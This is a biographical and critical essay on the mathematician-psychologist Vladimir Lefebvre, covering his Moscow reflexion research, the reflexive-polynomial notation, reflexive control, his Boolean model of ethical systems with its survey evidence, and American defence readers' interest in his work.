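# Vladimir Lefebvre: his career from Moscow reflexion research to the University of California, Irvine

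## Education and the Moscow Methodological Circle, 1936 to the mid-1960s

Vladimir Alexandrovich Lefebvre (22 September 1936 – 9 April 2020) was a Soviet-born mathematician and psychologist who began his career in Moscow and continued it at the University of California, Irvine, after emigrating in 1974. Throughout his career he studied how people picture themselves and one another when they make decisions. In the 1960s he introduced the idea of reflexive control, which means giving an opponent grounds that will lead them to the decision one wants. In 1982 he published *Algebra of Conscience*, a mathematical treatment of moral choice. In *V.A. Lefebvre at 80*, Smolyan (2016), an admirer who had been his co-author, considers it probably Lefebvre's main book. Miroshnichenko (2022), writing with more detachment in *The Algebra of Cosmic Intelligence*, places him among the later heirs of cybernetics,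 the science of control and communication, and traces even his speculations about minds in outer space to his early interest in reflexion.

### What reflexion means

Reflexion is forming an image of one's own or another person's thinking, which can itself include images of thinking. Suppose a phone call between Anna and Boris drops. Anna thinks Boris is about to ring back, and if they both dial at once, both will find the line engaged, so she waits. Then it occurs to her that Boris may be waiting too, expecting her to ring because she placed the original call. She decides to ring him because her image of his thinking now includes what he expects her to do.

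Philosophers had used the term "reflexion" long before Lefebvre. Locke used it to mean the mind's observation of its own states, and Kant complained that psychology in Locke's tradition could neither clearly define nor measure its objects. *Polyphonic Personology of V.A. Lefebvre* (Semenov, 2017) discusses Lefebvre's attempt to describe reflexion mathematically in light of Kant's complaint.

Lefebvre described the attempt in similar terms in an interview that Petrovsky (2013) published as *The Cosmism of Lefebvre's Reflexion*. He said that a physicist who is asked what acceleration is will point to a model, the slope of a graph of speed. A psychologist who is asked what guilt is will say something like "a negative experience of one's own action", which only restates the question at greater length. Lefebvre wanted a model for guilt too, and he started by drawing the person as a little man.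 A second little man, inside the first one's head, is the image that the person has of himself without being aware of it. A third, inside the head of the second, is the self-image of which he is aware. Awareness is then an inner seeing of oneself seeing oneself. Lefebvre later replaced the drawings with algebraic formulas in which operators stood for acts of awareness. He gave this account some fifty years after his first work on the subject, and hindsight may have made the order of the steps neater.

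### From Leningrad to a mathematics degree

Lefebvre came from Leningrad, now St Petersburg, and as a child lived through the German siege of the city. Around 1950 he moved with his parents to Moscow, where he finished school and went to work. He studied by correspondence while working and graduated from Moscow State University in 1963. He then worked intensively on military cybernetics research for the defence establishment.

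Accounts differ on which faculty gave him the degree. Semenov names the "physico-mathematical faculty". Petrovsky, in a joking footnote to the interview, contrasts the mathematics he had learned at a specialist school with Lefebvre's *mekhmat* mathematics. *Mekhmat* is the everyday Russian name for the Faculty of Mechanics and Mathematics. The footnote is weak evidence, but it fits the university's structure. Physics and mathematics have had separate faculties there since the 1930s, so a graduate of 1963 could hardly have come from a joint one. Lefebvre's faculty was therefore more likely Mechanics and Mathematics, and Semenov was probably describing it loosely.

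### Zinoviev's logic circle and Shchedrovitsky's seminar

From the late 1950s, well before he graduated, Lefebvre took part in the Moscow Methodological Circle, an informal seminar on logic and method led by the philosopher Georgy Shchedrovitsky. The seminar grew out of an earlier group at the university's philosophy faculty, the Moscow Logical Circle, whose leading figure was Alexander Zinoviev, then a doctoral student and later a specialist in many-valued logic.

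Soviet philosophers could return to logic only in 1946. *The Story of Moscow's Methodological Circle* (2026), published in the student magazine of ILLC, Amsterdam's logic institute, says the subject soon became a refuge for people who wanted to do research free of official ideology. The group still began with Marx. Zinoviev wanted to describe how Marx had reasoned in *Capital*, in categories general enough that Marx's procedure would be one instance of them. Without such categories, he wrote in a passage quoted in Grigorishin's *Georgy Shchedrovitsky's Philosophical Search and the Methodological School* (2022), the only answer to someone who asked how Marx had done it would be to read *Capital*.

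Zinoviev and Shchedrovitsky then split over what logic should be. Zinoviev wanted to keep studying it formally, while Shchedrovitsky wanted a theory of what people actually do when they reason, which drew his group towards psychology.

Historians disagree about whether the result was a new circle or the old one under another leader. Rindzevičiūtė (2015), in *The Future as an Intellectual Technology in the Soviet Union*, describes a single network that began as a student discussion group and centred first on Zinoviev, then from 1958 on Shchedrovitsky. Shchedrovitsky's son, Peter Shchedrovitsky (2019), also treats it as one circle in *What is thinking?*, with several research programmes taking shape inside it between 1952 and 1963, some in parallel and some in succession. Grigorishin argues for two circles with different aims and values, and dates the end of the first to 1957. The ILLC account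 puts its collapse as early as 1954. The disagreement matters little for Lefebvre's biography, because he arrived around the time Shchedrovitsky took charge or later, and was shaped by the circle under Shchedrovitsky's leadership.

Kuznetsova (2016), in *Soviet Philosophical Underground*, recalls that university philosophy students of her generation, the 1960s, learned about Hegel from Lenin's notebooks and about Feuerbach from Engels, and encountered little twentieth-century philosophy. Home seminars spread in the late 1950s and the 1960s, during the political thaw under Khrushchev, among historians, artists and mathematicians as well as philosophers. These seminars had no official standing and brought no privileges, but their members could choose their own problems. Shchedrovitsky's group turned to authors outside Marxism, including Husserl and Popper.

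Shchedrovitsky's seminar first met in his room in his parents' flat, which held about fifteen people, and later in a hall at the Institute of Psychology that held about a hundred. Members did not discuss politics there. Kuznetsova writes that every regular seminar eventually acquired an informer, whom the members usually identified but did not expel, because a debate about correct thinking gave him nothing to report. The circle also taped everything, and when KGB officers eventually went through the tapes, they found nothing of interest.

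The tapes also had an intellectual purpose. Shchedrovitsky held that thinking is a collective achievement, and he expected listeners to pay more attention to how a speaker reached a result than to the result itself. A single report could take two to eight sessions of three hours each, because anyone could interrupt at any step to ask what exactly the speaker had just done. The chairman separated requests for clarification from objections, and commentators could talk for longer than the speaker. Afterwards members transcribed the recording and analysed the discussion again, which Kuznetsova compares to going over a finished game of chess at home. She was a student in the 1960s, so some of her detail may come from the years when Lefebvre was already moving away from the circle.

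By her account, working in the seminar ruled out a prestigious post or a dissertation. The audience changed constantly, and she counts no more than thirty people as true followers of Shchedrovitsky. A mathematician with a job elsewhere had less to lose than a lecturer in philosophy, and he would not have been unusual there. *The Interaction of Unofficial Philosophy and the Scientific-Technical Community in the Late USSR* (Khandozhko, 2017) describes Soviet physicists who pursued philosophy in the same decades, both in groups of friends and in the official "methodological seminars" of their institutes.

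### Two papers from the circle

Inside the circle, Lefebvre worked most closely with Shchedrovitsky and Erik Yudin. Yudin and another member, Vadim Sadovsky, later founded the Soviet school of systems methodology, the study of how to investigate an object as a system of connected parts. Two of Lefebvre's papers from these years directly concern the circle's programme.

In 1963 he contributed a short paper, "On the difference between the 'process of solving' and the 'method of solving' problems", to the second congress of the Soviet Society of Psychologists. Shchedrovitsky and Nikita Alekseev had begun to study the organisation of thinking, and Lefebvre, as Semenov summarises it, offered his own interpretation of the structure of methods of solution. His basic claim was that solving a problem is distinct from the method of solving it. In long division, for example, the process is what a particular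 child does over a particular sum, including any hesitations, slips and corrections, and an observer can record all of it. The method is the ordered set of steps that the child is trying to follow and that a teacher can pass on to other children. A record of one attempt does not contain the method, because the child may depart from it at any point. The distinction was useful to a circle that wanted logic to deal with real thinking, because its members could study methods without reducing them to a description of what went on in one person's head.

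Lefebvre, Shchedrovitsky and Yudin's joint paper of 1965, "The 'natural' and the 'artificial' in semiotic systems", appeared in the proceedings of a conference on the study of systems and structures, published by the Academy of Sciences. It applied the contrast between what develops by itself and what people make on purpose to systems of signs, such as languages and notations. Language shows why the contrast is needed. Nobody decided that English should lose most of its case endings, and a linguist can study the loss much as a geologist studies erosion. Yet people do design alphabets, spelling rules and chemical symbols, and they correct one another by them. Anyone trying to explain a sign system, or especially to reform one, has to know which kind of change is involved.

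Semenov lists several ideas from this collaboration that became classic in the circle's methodology, including the separation of the natural from the artificial, a picture of consciousness as a display board, and the notion that control can be reflexive. He credits the last two with shaping how Lefebvre and the rest of the circle came to treat reflexion in conflict. He does not separate Lefebvre's share in the joint paper from that of his co-authors. His dating is also doubtful, since he places the collaboration around 1970, although the paper came out in 1965 and, by his own account, Lefebvre was active in the circle only until the mid-1960s.

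### Two interests in reflexion

The same conference volume carried a paper by Lefebvre alone on the logic of reflexive games, a subject on which he and Shchedrovitsky diverged. In the circle, reflexion meant awareness of the means and methods of one's own thinking. Members practised it as a group, with a blackboard and a tape recorder, to think better. Shchedrovitsky later based management training on it, teaching managers to examine and set their own goals. Rindzevičiūtė writes that Shchedrovitsky's core belief was that knowledge could serve as an instrument of governance.

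Lefebvre wanted to describe reflexion formally, as a feature of the people under study, who were often in conflict. Kuznetsova's comparison with chess can illustrate how this differed from Shchedrovitsky's approach. Shchedrovitsky's participants went over the game afterwards to see how they had been thinking, while Lefebvre's player is still at the board, trying to work out what an unhelpful opponent expects him to do. Images of images were therefore important in Lefebvre's work, because a person facing an adversary often needs to consider how the adversary pictures them, which isn't necessary when reviewing one's own method.

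Semenov, a pupil of Shchedrovitsky, labels the two approaches to reflexion inconsistently. In one passage he calls Lefebvre's approach "sociotechnical" and describes Shchedrovitsky's as concerned with norms and activity. In another he calls the circle's approach sociotechnical and Lefebvre's natural-scientific. The underlying difference is more consistent, with Lefebvre treating reflexion as something a scientist could model with logic and mathematics, and the circle treating it as a discipline for thinkers. Semenov also says that Lefebvre's ideas influenced the circle's later work on reflexion.

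By the mid-1960s Lefebvre was no longer active in the circle. Semenov says that he had left but gives no reason, and the disagreement over reflexion is at most a plausible one. Grigorishin dates a change in the circle's whole research programme to 1964, around when Lefebvre left, though nothing connects the two events. Lefebvre's defence research was also taking him into closed institutions with problems of their own. A personal quarrel seems unlikely to have been the cause, or at least to have lasted, because some years later Lefebvre invited Shchedrovitsky, who was then in political disgrace, to give a series of talks at Lefebvre's own seminar.

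## Military cybernetics and reflexive games in Moscow, 1963 to 1974

Lefebvre spent much of the 1960s in military research, the least documented part of his career. Semenov writes that Lefebvre was still working on military cybernetics at closed defence enterprises at the end of the decade, but does not name the enterprises or date particular posts. He describes the tasks only as military applications of engineering psychology, the study of how to fit machines and procedures to the people who operate them. Semenov later spoke at Lefebvre's open seminar, but nothing in his account suggests first-hand knowledge of the closed institutes. Smolyan says only that Lefebvre began in the mid-1960s by modelling strategic conflicts.

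In a study for the American military, *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective*, Chotikul (1986) reports Lefebvre's claim that the theory of reflexive control had become top secret in the Soviet Union "within the past few years". Lefebvre had by then lived in the United States for twelve years, so he could have known of such a decision only at second hand. While he was in Moscow he published the theory openly, in conference papers, two books and a yearbook of the Academy of Sciences. Those publications don't show what the military did with the theory.

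### A notation for pictures of pictures

Lefebvre published two papers in 1965. One was the paper on the logic of reflexive games that marked his divergence from Shchedrovitsky. Shankin's *Extension of V. A. Lefevre's reflexion theory* (1992) cites the other, an eight-page paper on self-organising and "self-reflexive" systems. Lefebvre published another paper on reflexive games in a Leningrad collection on engineering psychology in 1966, and his first book, *Conflicting Structures*, in 1967. By Smolyan's account the book quickly won wide recognition, and a second edition followed in 1973.

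In the games paper and the book, Lefebvre proposed a language for describing who has which picture of a situation. He summarized it in a 1969 essay, *Systems Comparable to the Researcher in Perfection*. T stands for the situation as an outside observer would describe it, and X and Y are two people in it. Tx is X's picture of the situation. Each letter added on the right adds another person's view, so Txy is Y's picture of X's picture. A sum of such terms, which Lefebvre called a reflexive polynomial, describes the whole state of affairs.

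Addition here only lists the pictures that exist. The order of the terms does not matter, and neither does repeating one, because a second copy of a text gives the reader no new information. A final letter shared by several terms can be factored out, so Ty + Txy becomes (T + Tx)y. The bracket contains Y's inner world, the situation as Y sees it.

Lefebvre often had to explain how he could add a piece of reality, T, to a person's picture of it, Tx. He answered that both terms are descriptions by the same outside researcher, who could write "from my point of view" after each one but omits it for simplicity.

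The dropped phone call between Anna (X) and Boris (Y) can serve as T. Before either of them has given it a thought, the polynomial is simply T. Suppose that both become aware of the situation at the same moment. Lefebvre's rule for joint awareness keeps T and adds the whole previous state as each person sees it, so a state Ω turns into T + Ωx + Ωy. Starting from T, this gives:

T + Tx + Ty

Multiplying T by 1 + x + y gives the same result. The 1 keeps what was there before, while x and y add Anna's and Boris's pictures of it. If both of them now become aware of this new state as well, the rule gives:

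T + Tx + Ty + Txx + Tyx + Txy + Tyy

A second multiplication by 1 + x + y produces nine terms, but Tx and Ty each occur twice, which leaves these seven.

| Term | In words |
|---|---|
| T | The dropped call, as an outside observer describes it |
| Tx | Anna's picture of the dropped call |
| Ty | Boris's picture of the dropped call |
| Txx | Anna's picture of her own picture |
| Tyx | Anna's picture of Boris's picture |
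| Txy | Boris's picture of Anna's picture |
| Tyy | Boris's picture of his own picture |

A third step gives fifteen terms, and n steps give 2^(n+1) − 1. One of the fifteen is Txyx, Anna's picture of Boris's picture of her picture. She needs it to work out that Boris is waiting because he expects her to ring. The polynomial records only who has a picture of what, not what the picture contains, whether it is accurate or what anyone will do because of it.

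### Reflexive control and the rat in the sewer

According to Smolyan, Lefebvre first described reflexive control in the mid-1960s, while he was also developing the polynomials. In reflexive control, as Thomas (2004) renders it in English, one enemy "transmits the reasons or bases for making decisions" to another. Thomas says the concept appeared in Soviet military literature thirty years before he wrote, or around 1974, but civilian researchers were using the term earlier. The yearbook that printed Lefebvre's 1969 essay opens with a survey by Blauberg, Sadovsky and Yudin, who list reflexive control among the subjects of Soviet systems research.

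The essay includes a worked example that Lefebvre took from the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. A sewer rat takes only small bites of unfamiliar food until several days have passed without harm, and then eats freely. Ashby compared rats with long and short memories. A poisoner can put down harmless bait until a rat with a long memory has learned to trust it, and then add the poison. A rat with a short memory never learns to trust the bait, so it keeps taking small bites and survives.

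Lefebvre asked whether the rat with the long memory was really doomed. With X for the rat and Y for the poisoner, he wrote Ashby's situation as:

Ω₁ = T + Tx + (T + Tx)y

The rat has a picture of its surroundings. The poisoner has a picture of the surroundings too, and also a picture of what the rat sees. He wants the rat to see the food as safe, and he brings this about with the harmless bait. Lefebvre wrote the transfer as:

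Txy → Tx

The left side is the rat's picture as the poisoner imagines it, and the right side is the picture the rat then actually has. This is an example of reflexive control because the poisoner supplies the picture on which the rat bases its decision to eat, rather than forcing it to eat.

If the rat realises what is going on, the situation becomes:

Ω₂ = T + Ω₁x + (T + Tx)y

The poisoner's part of the polynomial has not changed, and he still believes that the rat sees only its surroundings. The rat's inner world now contains the whole earlier situation, including Txyx, its picture of the poisoner's picture of what it sees, so the plan to poison the rat will fail. Lefebvre treated the rat's realisation as an operation on the polynomial and wrote it with an integral sign, because the unchanged part carries over much like the constant of integration in calculus.

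Lefebvre's example ends there, but the rat could now use the same method on the poisoner. If it kept visiting the bait as if it suspected nothing, he might keep relying on a useless trap. In the notation, this would be Tyx → Ty, the same transfer with the letters exchanged.

The notation distinguishes a rat that has understood the poisoner's plan from one that has an equally good memory but has not understood it. Lefebvre thought that the notation made vague words such as "guessed" unnecessary. However, his operation describes the rat's state after the guess and gives no way to predict whether or when the rat will make it. In the interview with Petrovsky, he acknowledged that even a later algebraic model of a person's inner world had no predictive power until he connected it with observable choices.

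### When the object knows the theory

Lefebvre began the 1969 essay by declaring that the boom in cybernetics was over and that an age of criticism had begun. He argued that cyberneticians had developed no special methods for studying intellectual processes and had tried to reduce them to elementary physical or technical regularities. He proposed instead to classify research by the relation between the researcher and the object.

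In physics the relation is T + Tx, because the researcher forms a picture of the object but the object has no pictures of its own. The relation is more complicated in psychiatry, because the patient, Y, has a picture of the world, a picture of how the psychiatrist sees it, and a picture of what the psychiatrist thinks the patient's view is. Lefebvre wrote this last picture as Tyxy. He considered such structures no less real to a psychiatrist than brain tissue is to a neurophysiologist.

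The patient may also have read books on psychiatry, and the illness may take on features from them. In physics, Lefebvre wrote, an object's properties depend at most on the instrument the researcher applies to it. Here the theory itself has changed the object, so the psychiatrist has to assume that the patient knows the theory. This point does not depend on polynomials, which mainly help keep track of whose view is whose.

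Lefebvre then imagined an object that could reproduce every thought the researcher had. A researcher who believes in such an object cannot even set out to study it, because it will reproduce the plan of study too. Lefebvre considered this structure typical of religious thought. The researcher can still influence the object by changing his own state of mind, because the object's state depends on his.

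People in conflict sometimes assume that their opponents can foresee their choices. A cautious player will then look for the option that does the least damage even if the opponent knows about it, a rule known as maximin. Often no option is safe once the opponent knows it. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Either player will lose if the opponent can foresee the choice. Players can make their choices unpredictable, even to themselves, by tossing the coin. An opponent who works this out will toss a coin too. Lefebvre credited John von Neumann's game theory with showing how best to randomise in the simplest situations of this kind.

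He ended by applying the notation to science. A researcher may have one picture of an object from cybernetics and another from physics. She can reduce either picture to the other, or construct a new position from which to relate the two. Lefebvre thought constructing a new position was characteristic of scientific creativity. He called the arrangement that connects different pictures of one object a "configurator", a term he had discussed in *Conflicting Structures*.

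### Lefebvre and game theory

Smolyan believes that Lefebvre's concepts allowed a much richer description of conflict than traditional game theory did. Lefebvre's first paper on reflexive games appeared at least two years before the economist John Harsanyi published his theory of games with incomplete information in 1967 and 1968. Harsanyi's players are unsure of one another's aims, so they too face an endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

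Harsanyi, however, found a way to solve such games. He gave each player a "type" describing what the player wants and believes, and assumed that chance assigns the types with probabilities everybody knows. Each player can then choose the action with the highest expected payoff, and a theorist can look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by being the only one to switch. Lefebvre's polynomials include neither payoffs nor an equilibrium.

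The polynomial Ω₂ shows that the rat has understood the poisoner's plan, but it does not include the probability and values needed to calculate whether the rat should eat. Suppose a harmless meal is worth 1 to the rat, a poisoned one is worth −10, and refusing the food is worth 0. If the probability of poison is p, eating is worth (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p on average, so the rat should eat only if p is below 1/11.

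In 1976, Robert Aumann addressed a different part of the problem, common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Multiplying by 1 + x + y adds levels of this kind, but no finite number of multiplications produces common knowledge.

Russian researchers later combined nested images with game theory. Novikov, Korepanov and Chkhartishvili (2018), in *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making*, define a reflexive game by its players, their possible actions, their payoffs and a tree of beliefs about beliefs. The tree includes "phantom" players, such as Boris as Anna imagines him. In what they call an informational equilibrium, every player, real or phantom, takes the best action given that player's beliefs. Where the facts of the game are common knowledge, this is equivalent to a Nash equilibrium. They also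 assume that people always know their own beliefs, which would make Txx identical to Tx. Lefebvre distinguished the two because a person's awareness of their own picture was part of what he wanted to describe.

Novikov (2026) offers a standard for judging priority in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, which compares Soviet and Russian research on controlling organisations with Western mechanism design, the theory of setting rules for participants who have their own goals and information. As a leader of the Russian school, he has an interest in its reputation, but he does not award priority for an idea alone. Yuri Germeier studied games with a fixed order of moves in the 1970s. Novikov traces the simplest of these games to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg and credits Germeier with formulating it rigorously. He dates his own school's work on reflexive games to the twenty-first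 century.

By this standard, Lefebvre has a good claim to an early notation for nested images in conflict, but Harsanyi was first with a theory that solves games with nested beliefs. Lefebvre's earlier date does not show that he anticipated Harsanyi's result.

Semenov makes the stronger claim that, in simulated conflicts, Lefebvre's method could outplay an opponent who relied on classical game theory, which he describes as the traditional basis of strategy in Western military cybernetics. He gives no scores or references and does not describe the simulations. Von Neumann showed that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who randomises in the prescribed way can guarantee a certain average result whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies, for example, insight into an opponent's mind does not help if the opponent chooses by tossing a fair coin. Lefebvre's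 method could still have won if its opponents applied the theory badly, or if the simulation allowed one player to mislead the other about what game they were playing. Semenov's account does not give enough detail to check either possibility.

### Colleagues, TsEMI and the dissertation

In 1968 Lefebvre and Smolyan published *Algebra of Conflict* with Znanie, a popular science publisher. The book was short, with only 72 pages in its 2007 reissue. The psychologist Petrovsky recalls that many of his colleagues knew it from their youth, which suggests that people well outside military research read it.

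At about the same time, Lefebvre gathered an informal group to study reflexion using methods from psychology and cybernetics. Its members included Smolyan, Vladimir Lepsky, P. V. Baranov and A. F. Trudolyubov. Semenov cites a joint 1969 publication but does not describe the group's experiments or their results. He names three established scholars who supported the group: the systems engineer Dmitry Pospelov, the psychologist V. N. Pushkin, and Vadim Sadovsky from Shchedrovitsky's circle. Pospelov and Sadovsky also sat on the editorial board of the yearbook that published Lefebvre's 1969 essay, as did Lefebvre's former co-author Yudin and the psychologist Vladimir Zinchenko.

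This recognition helped Lefebvre move to an open institution, the Central Economic-Mathematical Institute (TsEMI) of the Academy of Sciences, which invited him to join its staff although he had no higher degree. In 1971 he defended a candidate dissertation, the Soviet counterpart of a doctorate, on reflexion in engineering psychology. Semenov calls it the first in the country on that subject. Zinchenko, who headed the department of engineering psychology at Moscow State University, and Alexei Leontiev, the dean of the university's psychology faculty, supported the dissertation. Lefebvre then developed what he called psychographics, a way of drawing how people in a conflict picture one another.

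At TsEMI, Lefebvre also ran a seminar on logic and methodology, where Pospelov, Pushkin and Sadovsky spoke alongside younger researchers. He invited Shchedrovitsky to the seminar, who had been in disgrace since signing a collective letter of protest in 1968. Semenov, one of the younger speakers, thinks the invitation took some civic courage. It gave Shchedrovitsky and his pupils a legal platform inside an Academy institute when official institutions offered them few opportunities.

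## Emigration, Irvine and "Algebra of Conscience", 1974 to 1991

Lefebvre left for the United States in 1974 with his wife and collaborator, Victorina Dubovskaya, who later published as Victorina Lefebvre. He gave his reasons in a 1982 press release from his new university, UC Irvine, titled *The United States and Soviet Union Are Separated by Something More*. He could not tolerate conditions in the Soviet Union, particularly in psychology. Soviet authorities had falsely declared political prisoners insane, and this convinced the couple that they had to leave. They were lucky that Soviet emigration policy was fairly relaxed in those years.

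Lefebvre became a lecturer in Irvine's School of Social Sciences in 1977 and a research psychologist there in 1978. Victorina was an assistant research psychologist in the same school. Semenov and some American colleagues call Lefebvre a professor, but the university's documents do not support the title. The 2013–14 *Annual Report* of Irvine's Institute for Mathematical Behavioral Sciences names him in a research group on measurement theory and describes his current projects, but its faculty list, which includes emeritus professors, omits him. Those who call him a professor are probably using the word loosely for a researcher who also taught.

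In 1977 he also published *The Structure of Awareness: Toward a Symbolic Language of Human Reflexion*, which gave English readers his Moscow notation for pictures of pictures. He then worked with William Batchelder, a mathematical psychologist at Irvine who later directed the institute. In a 1982 paper, they analysed a class of partitions of a graph. A graph here is a set of points, some joined by lines, and a partition sorts the points into separate groups. If the points are people, the lines can show who is on good terms with whom, which the reflexive polynomials did not show.

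### Good as 1, evil as 0

Lefebvre published "An algebraic model of ethical cognition" in the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology* in 1980, according to MaRDI's *List of research outcomes*, a catalogue of mathematical publications. *Algebra of Conscience* followed in 1982. Victorina translated it from Russian and helped with the research, and Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician known for work on game theory and conflict, wrote the foreword. According to the publisher's description, the book can use mathematics because an abstract term gets its meaning only from its relations to other terms. Lefebvre, who was interested in how good and evil interact, could therefore write them as 1 and 0 without deciding which acts are good.

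Lefebvre used Boolean algebra, in which every quantity is either 1 or 0, and let 1 stand for good and 0 for evil. A product is 1 only if both parts are 1, so 1 · 0 = 0. A sum is 1 if at least one part is 1, so 1 + 0 = 1. In the first ethical system, the product stands for compromise and the sum for confrontation, so a compromise between good and evil is evil, and a confrontation between them is good. The second ethical system swaps the operations, which makes the compromise good and the confrontation evil.

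For example, a doctor can spare a patient distress by lying about a cancer diagnosis. Sparing the patient is good (1) and lying is evil (0). In the first system the combination is 1 · 0 = 0, so the doctor should not lie. In the second it is 1 + 0 = 1, so the kind purpose justifies the lie.

So far the algebra only restates the old question of whether the end justifies the means. The less obvious result concerns opponents, and for this Lefebvre needed a rule for awareness. He wrote a person's picture of a situation as an exponent. If a is the value of the person and w the value of the person's picture, the person's "ethical status" is:

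a^w = a + (1 − w)

This is 0 only for 0¹, where a bad person sees the situation as good. A bad person who sees it as bad has the status 0⁰ = 1, so recognising evil counts in a person's favour, much as a feeling of guilt might.

Suppose hijackers have seized a plane, and the head of the rescue team must negotiate or attack. He pictures himself as good (1) and the hijackers as evil (0). His own value, a, is unspecified.

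| | First ethical system | Second ethical system |
|---|---|---|
| He negotiates (compromise) | w = 1 · 0 = 0, status a⁰ = 1 | w = 1 + 0 = 1, status a¹ = a |
| He attacks (confrontation) | w = 1 + 0 = 1, status a¹ = a | w = 1 · 0 = 0, status a⁰ = 1 |

In the first system, negotiating gives him a status of 1 whether or not he is good, while attacking gives him 1 only if he is already good. In the second system, attacking is the safe choice. If people tend to choose whatever raises their ethical status, those who reject compromise between good and evil will seek compromise with an opponent, and those who accept compromise between good and evil will refuse to compromise with an opponent. This was the book's central conclusion. The example leaves out another level of the model, which represents doubt about one's own pictures.

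The conclusion follows from rules that Lefebvre chose. With a different formula for awareness, a person's attitude to ends and means need not imply anything about their attitude to opponents. Lefebvre nevertheless believed that he had found relationships as fixed as those between pressure, density and heat in physics. To support that claim, he needed evidence about how people reason.

### Commandments, heroes and a questionnaire

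Lefebvre held that the first system predominated in the West and the second in the Soviet Union. Chotikul reports that he traced the difference to how each culture words its moral demands. Christian ethics prohibits evil, as the Ten Commandments do. The "Moral Code of the Builder of Communism" in the Communist Party's programme called on people to be honest, truthful and modest, and also ruthless towards enemies. Lefebvre argued that someone who has heard only a call to do good may still use evil when good requires it.

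He also looked at the heroes of literature and folklore, and sorted people in both systems into four types. In the first system, a saint seeks compromise and has a low opinion of himself, while a hero seeks compromise and has a high one. A philistine seeks conflict with a low opinion of himself, and a dissembler seeks it with a high one. In the second system, the saint and the hero seek conflict, while the philistine and the dissembler seek compromise. In *Vladimir Lefebvre's Theory of Two Systems of Ethical Cognition* (2016), Stuart Umpleby, a management scholar at George Washington University, lists Jesus, Lincoln, Joseph McCarthy and Nixon as examples for the first system, and Lenin, Stalin, Khrushchev and Brezhnev for the second. Umpleby classes Khrushchev as the Soviet philistine because he compromised with Kennedy over the missiles in Cuba.

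To get direct evidence, Lefebvre gave a questionnaire to 62 Americans and 84 recent Soviet immigrants to the United States. Four of its statements were about ends and means.

| Statement | Americans agreeing | Soviet immigrants agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor should conceal cancer from a patient to reduce suffering | 8% | 89% |
| A wrongdoer can be punished beyond the law to deter others | 11.5% | 84.5% |
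| One may give false evidence to keep an innocent person out of jail | 20% | 65% |
| One may send a close friend a cheat sheet in a competitive exam | 8% | 62% |

He also put each statement in the negative, which guards against people who agree with anything. The answers about the cheat sheet were consistent, with 90% of the Americans and 37.5% of the immigrants agreeing that one must not send it. But 84.5% of the immigrants had agreed that punishment may exceed the law's limits, and 28% agreed that it must stay within them. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in eight agreed with both statements.

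Two other questions tested the prediction about opponents. Asked whether a good person would refuse to seek compromise with an insolent one, 24% of Americans and 74% of immigrants said yes. The other question described the hijacked plane, where the rescuers could kill the two terrorists without injuring the passengers or first try to persuade them to surrender. About 25% of Americans and 55% of immigrants thought the commander was right not to negotiate. The margins of error UC Irvine published with these figures imply samples of about 90 Americans and 110 immigrants, so these results come from a larger sample than the first set.

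The differences are far too large to be sampling error, but they support the second half of the theory less strongly than the first. The margin of error on the hijacking question was about nine points, so the immigrants' 55% is compatible with an even split.

### Objections to the two systems

People who chose to leave the Soviet Union were not representative of those who stayed. This could strengthen the result, because émigrés had more reason than most to reject Soviet values and still gave "Soviet" answers. But the two groups being compared may also have differed in age, education or religion, and a comparison of percentages cannot separate the effects of these differences from those of ethical system.

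Some answers may also reflect local custom. In 1961 Donald Oken found that about nine in ten doctors at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979 Dennis Novack and colleagues found that nearly all the American doctors they surveyed preferred to tell them. American medicine had reversed its practice in less than twenty years without any obvious change in Americans' underlying ethical system. The question on which Lefebvre's two groups differed most was therefore a poor test of that system.

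Lefebvre also generalised from two groups of respondents to two civilisations. Umpleby writes that Lefebvre believed people absorb one system early in life and respond first in its terms, but can learn the other and use it when the first is not working. This allows for exceptions but makes the theory harder to refute, since an "American" answer from a Russian can always count as learned.

Umpleby tried the contrast on conference audiences with a story about two castles. Each castle sends a hero to meet a dragon, one with open arms and the other with a sword, and the dragon burns both heroes. Umpleby asked listeners which castle they would rather live in. He reports that more of them chose the swordsman's castle the closer he was to Moscow, and fewer the closer he was to California. The exception was the Pentagon, where almost everyone chose the swordsman's. He gives no counts, so his account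 is too anecdotal to be a replication, but the Pentagon result suggests that profession can matter as much as country, which is hard to fit into a theory of national cultures.

In 1990 Harvey Wheeler, a political scientist and co-author of the nuclear-war novel *Fail-Safe*, edited a volume on Lefebvre's work, *The Structure of Human Reflexion*. Lefebvre contributed a long chapter on a hypothetical "processor" in the human mind that models oneself and others, which he applied to personality, cultural conflict, musical scales and quantum mechanics. Most of the commentators were favourable, while others offered different interpretations or proposed changes to the model. The commentators included distinguished outsiders, such as the psychologist Robert Zajonc and the mathematician Louis Kauffman, but also Victorina Lefebvre, Rapoport, Batchelder and Jack Adams-Webber, a psychologist who had written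 a paper with the Lefebvres in 1986. The volume shows that serious scholars found the model interesting, but these ties make it less useful as an independent assessment.

Lefebvre said publicly that the Western ethical system was superior to the Soviet one, though the book did not rank them. He saw Stalin's terror as in a sense the logical outcome of the Soviet ethical system, which permits evil means and forbids compromise with enemies. He was also "very pessimistic" about dialogue between the superpowers. He said that when Jimmy Carter kissed Brezhnev at their meeting in Vienna, Americans saw ordinary Christian behaviour, while Soviets saw weakness.

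### Explaining reflexive control to American defence readers

In the tense early 1980s, American defence analysts were interested in opinions of this kind and in Lefebvre's earlier theory of how to steer an opponent's decisions. Semenov writes that Lefebvre worked with civilian and military corporations in the United States. In 1984 Lefebvre and Victorina wrote a report on reflexive control for Science Applications, Inc., a defence contractor.

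Diane Chotikul's 1986 study shows how military researchers received Lefebvre's work. Chotikul was a research technician at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, and wrote the study for a military test force concerned with disrupting an enemy's command and communications. She read the open literature and interviewed two Soviet émigrés. Her work was exploratory, and she said she hoped to provoke disagreement.

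She examined four hypotheses: that Soviet leaders had practised reflexive control long before anyone formalised it, that it was an integral part of Soviet military decision-making, that cybernetics had helped turn the practice into a theory, and that the theory was more advanced than Americans realised. To support the last, she cited the interest of Colonel-General V. V. Druzhinin of the Soviet General Staff and Lefebvre's second-hand claim that the subject had recently become top secret.

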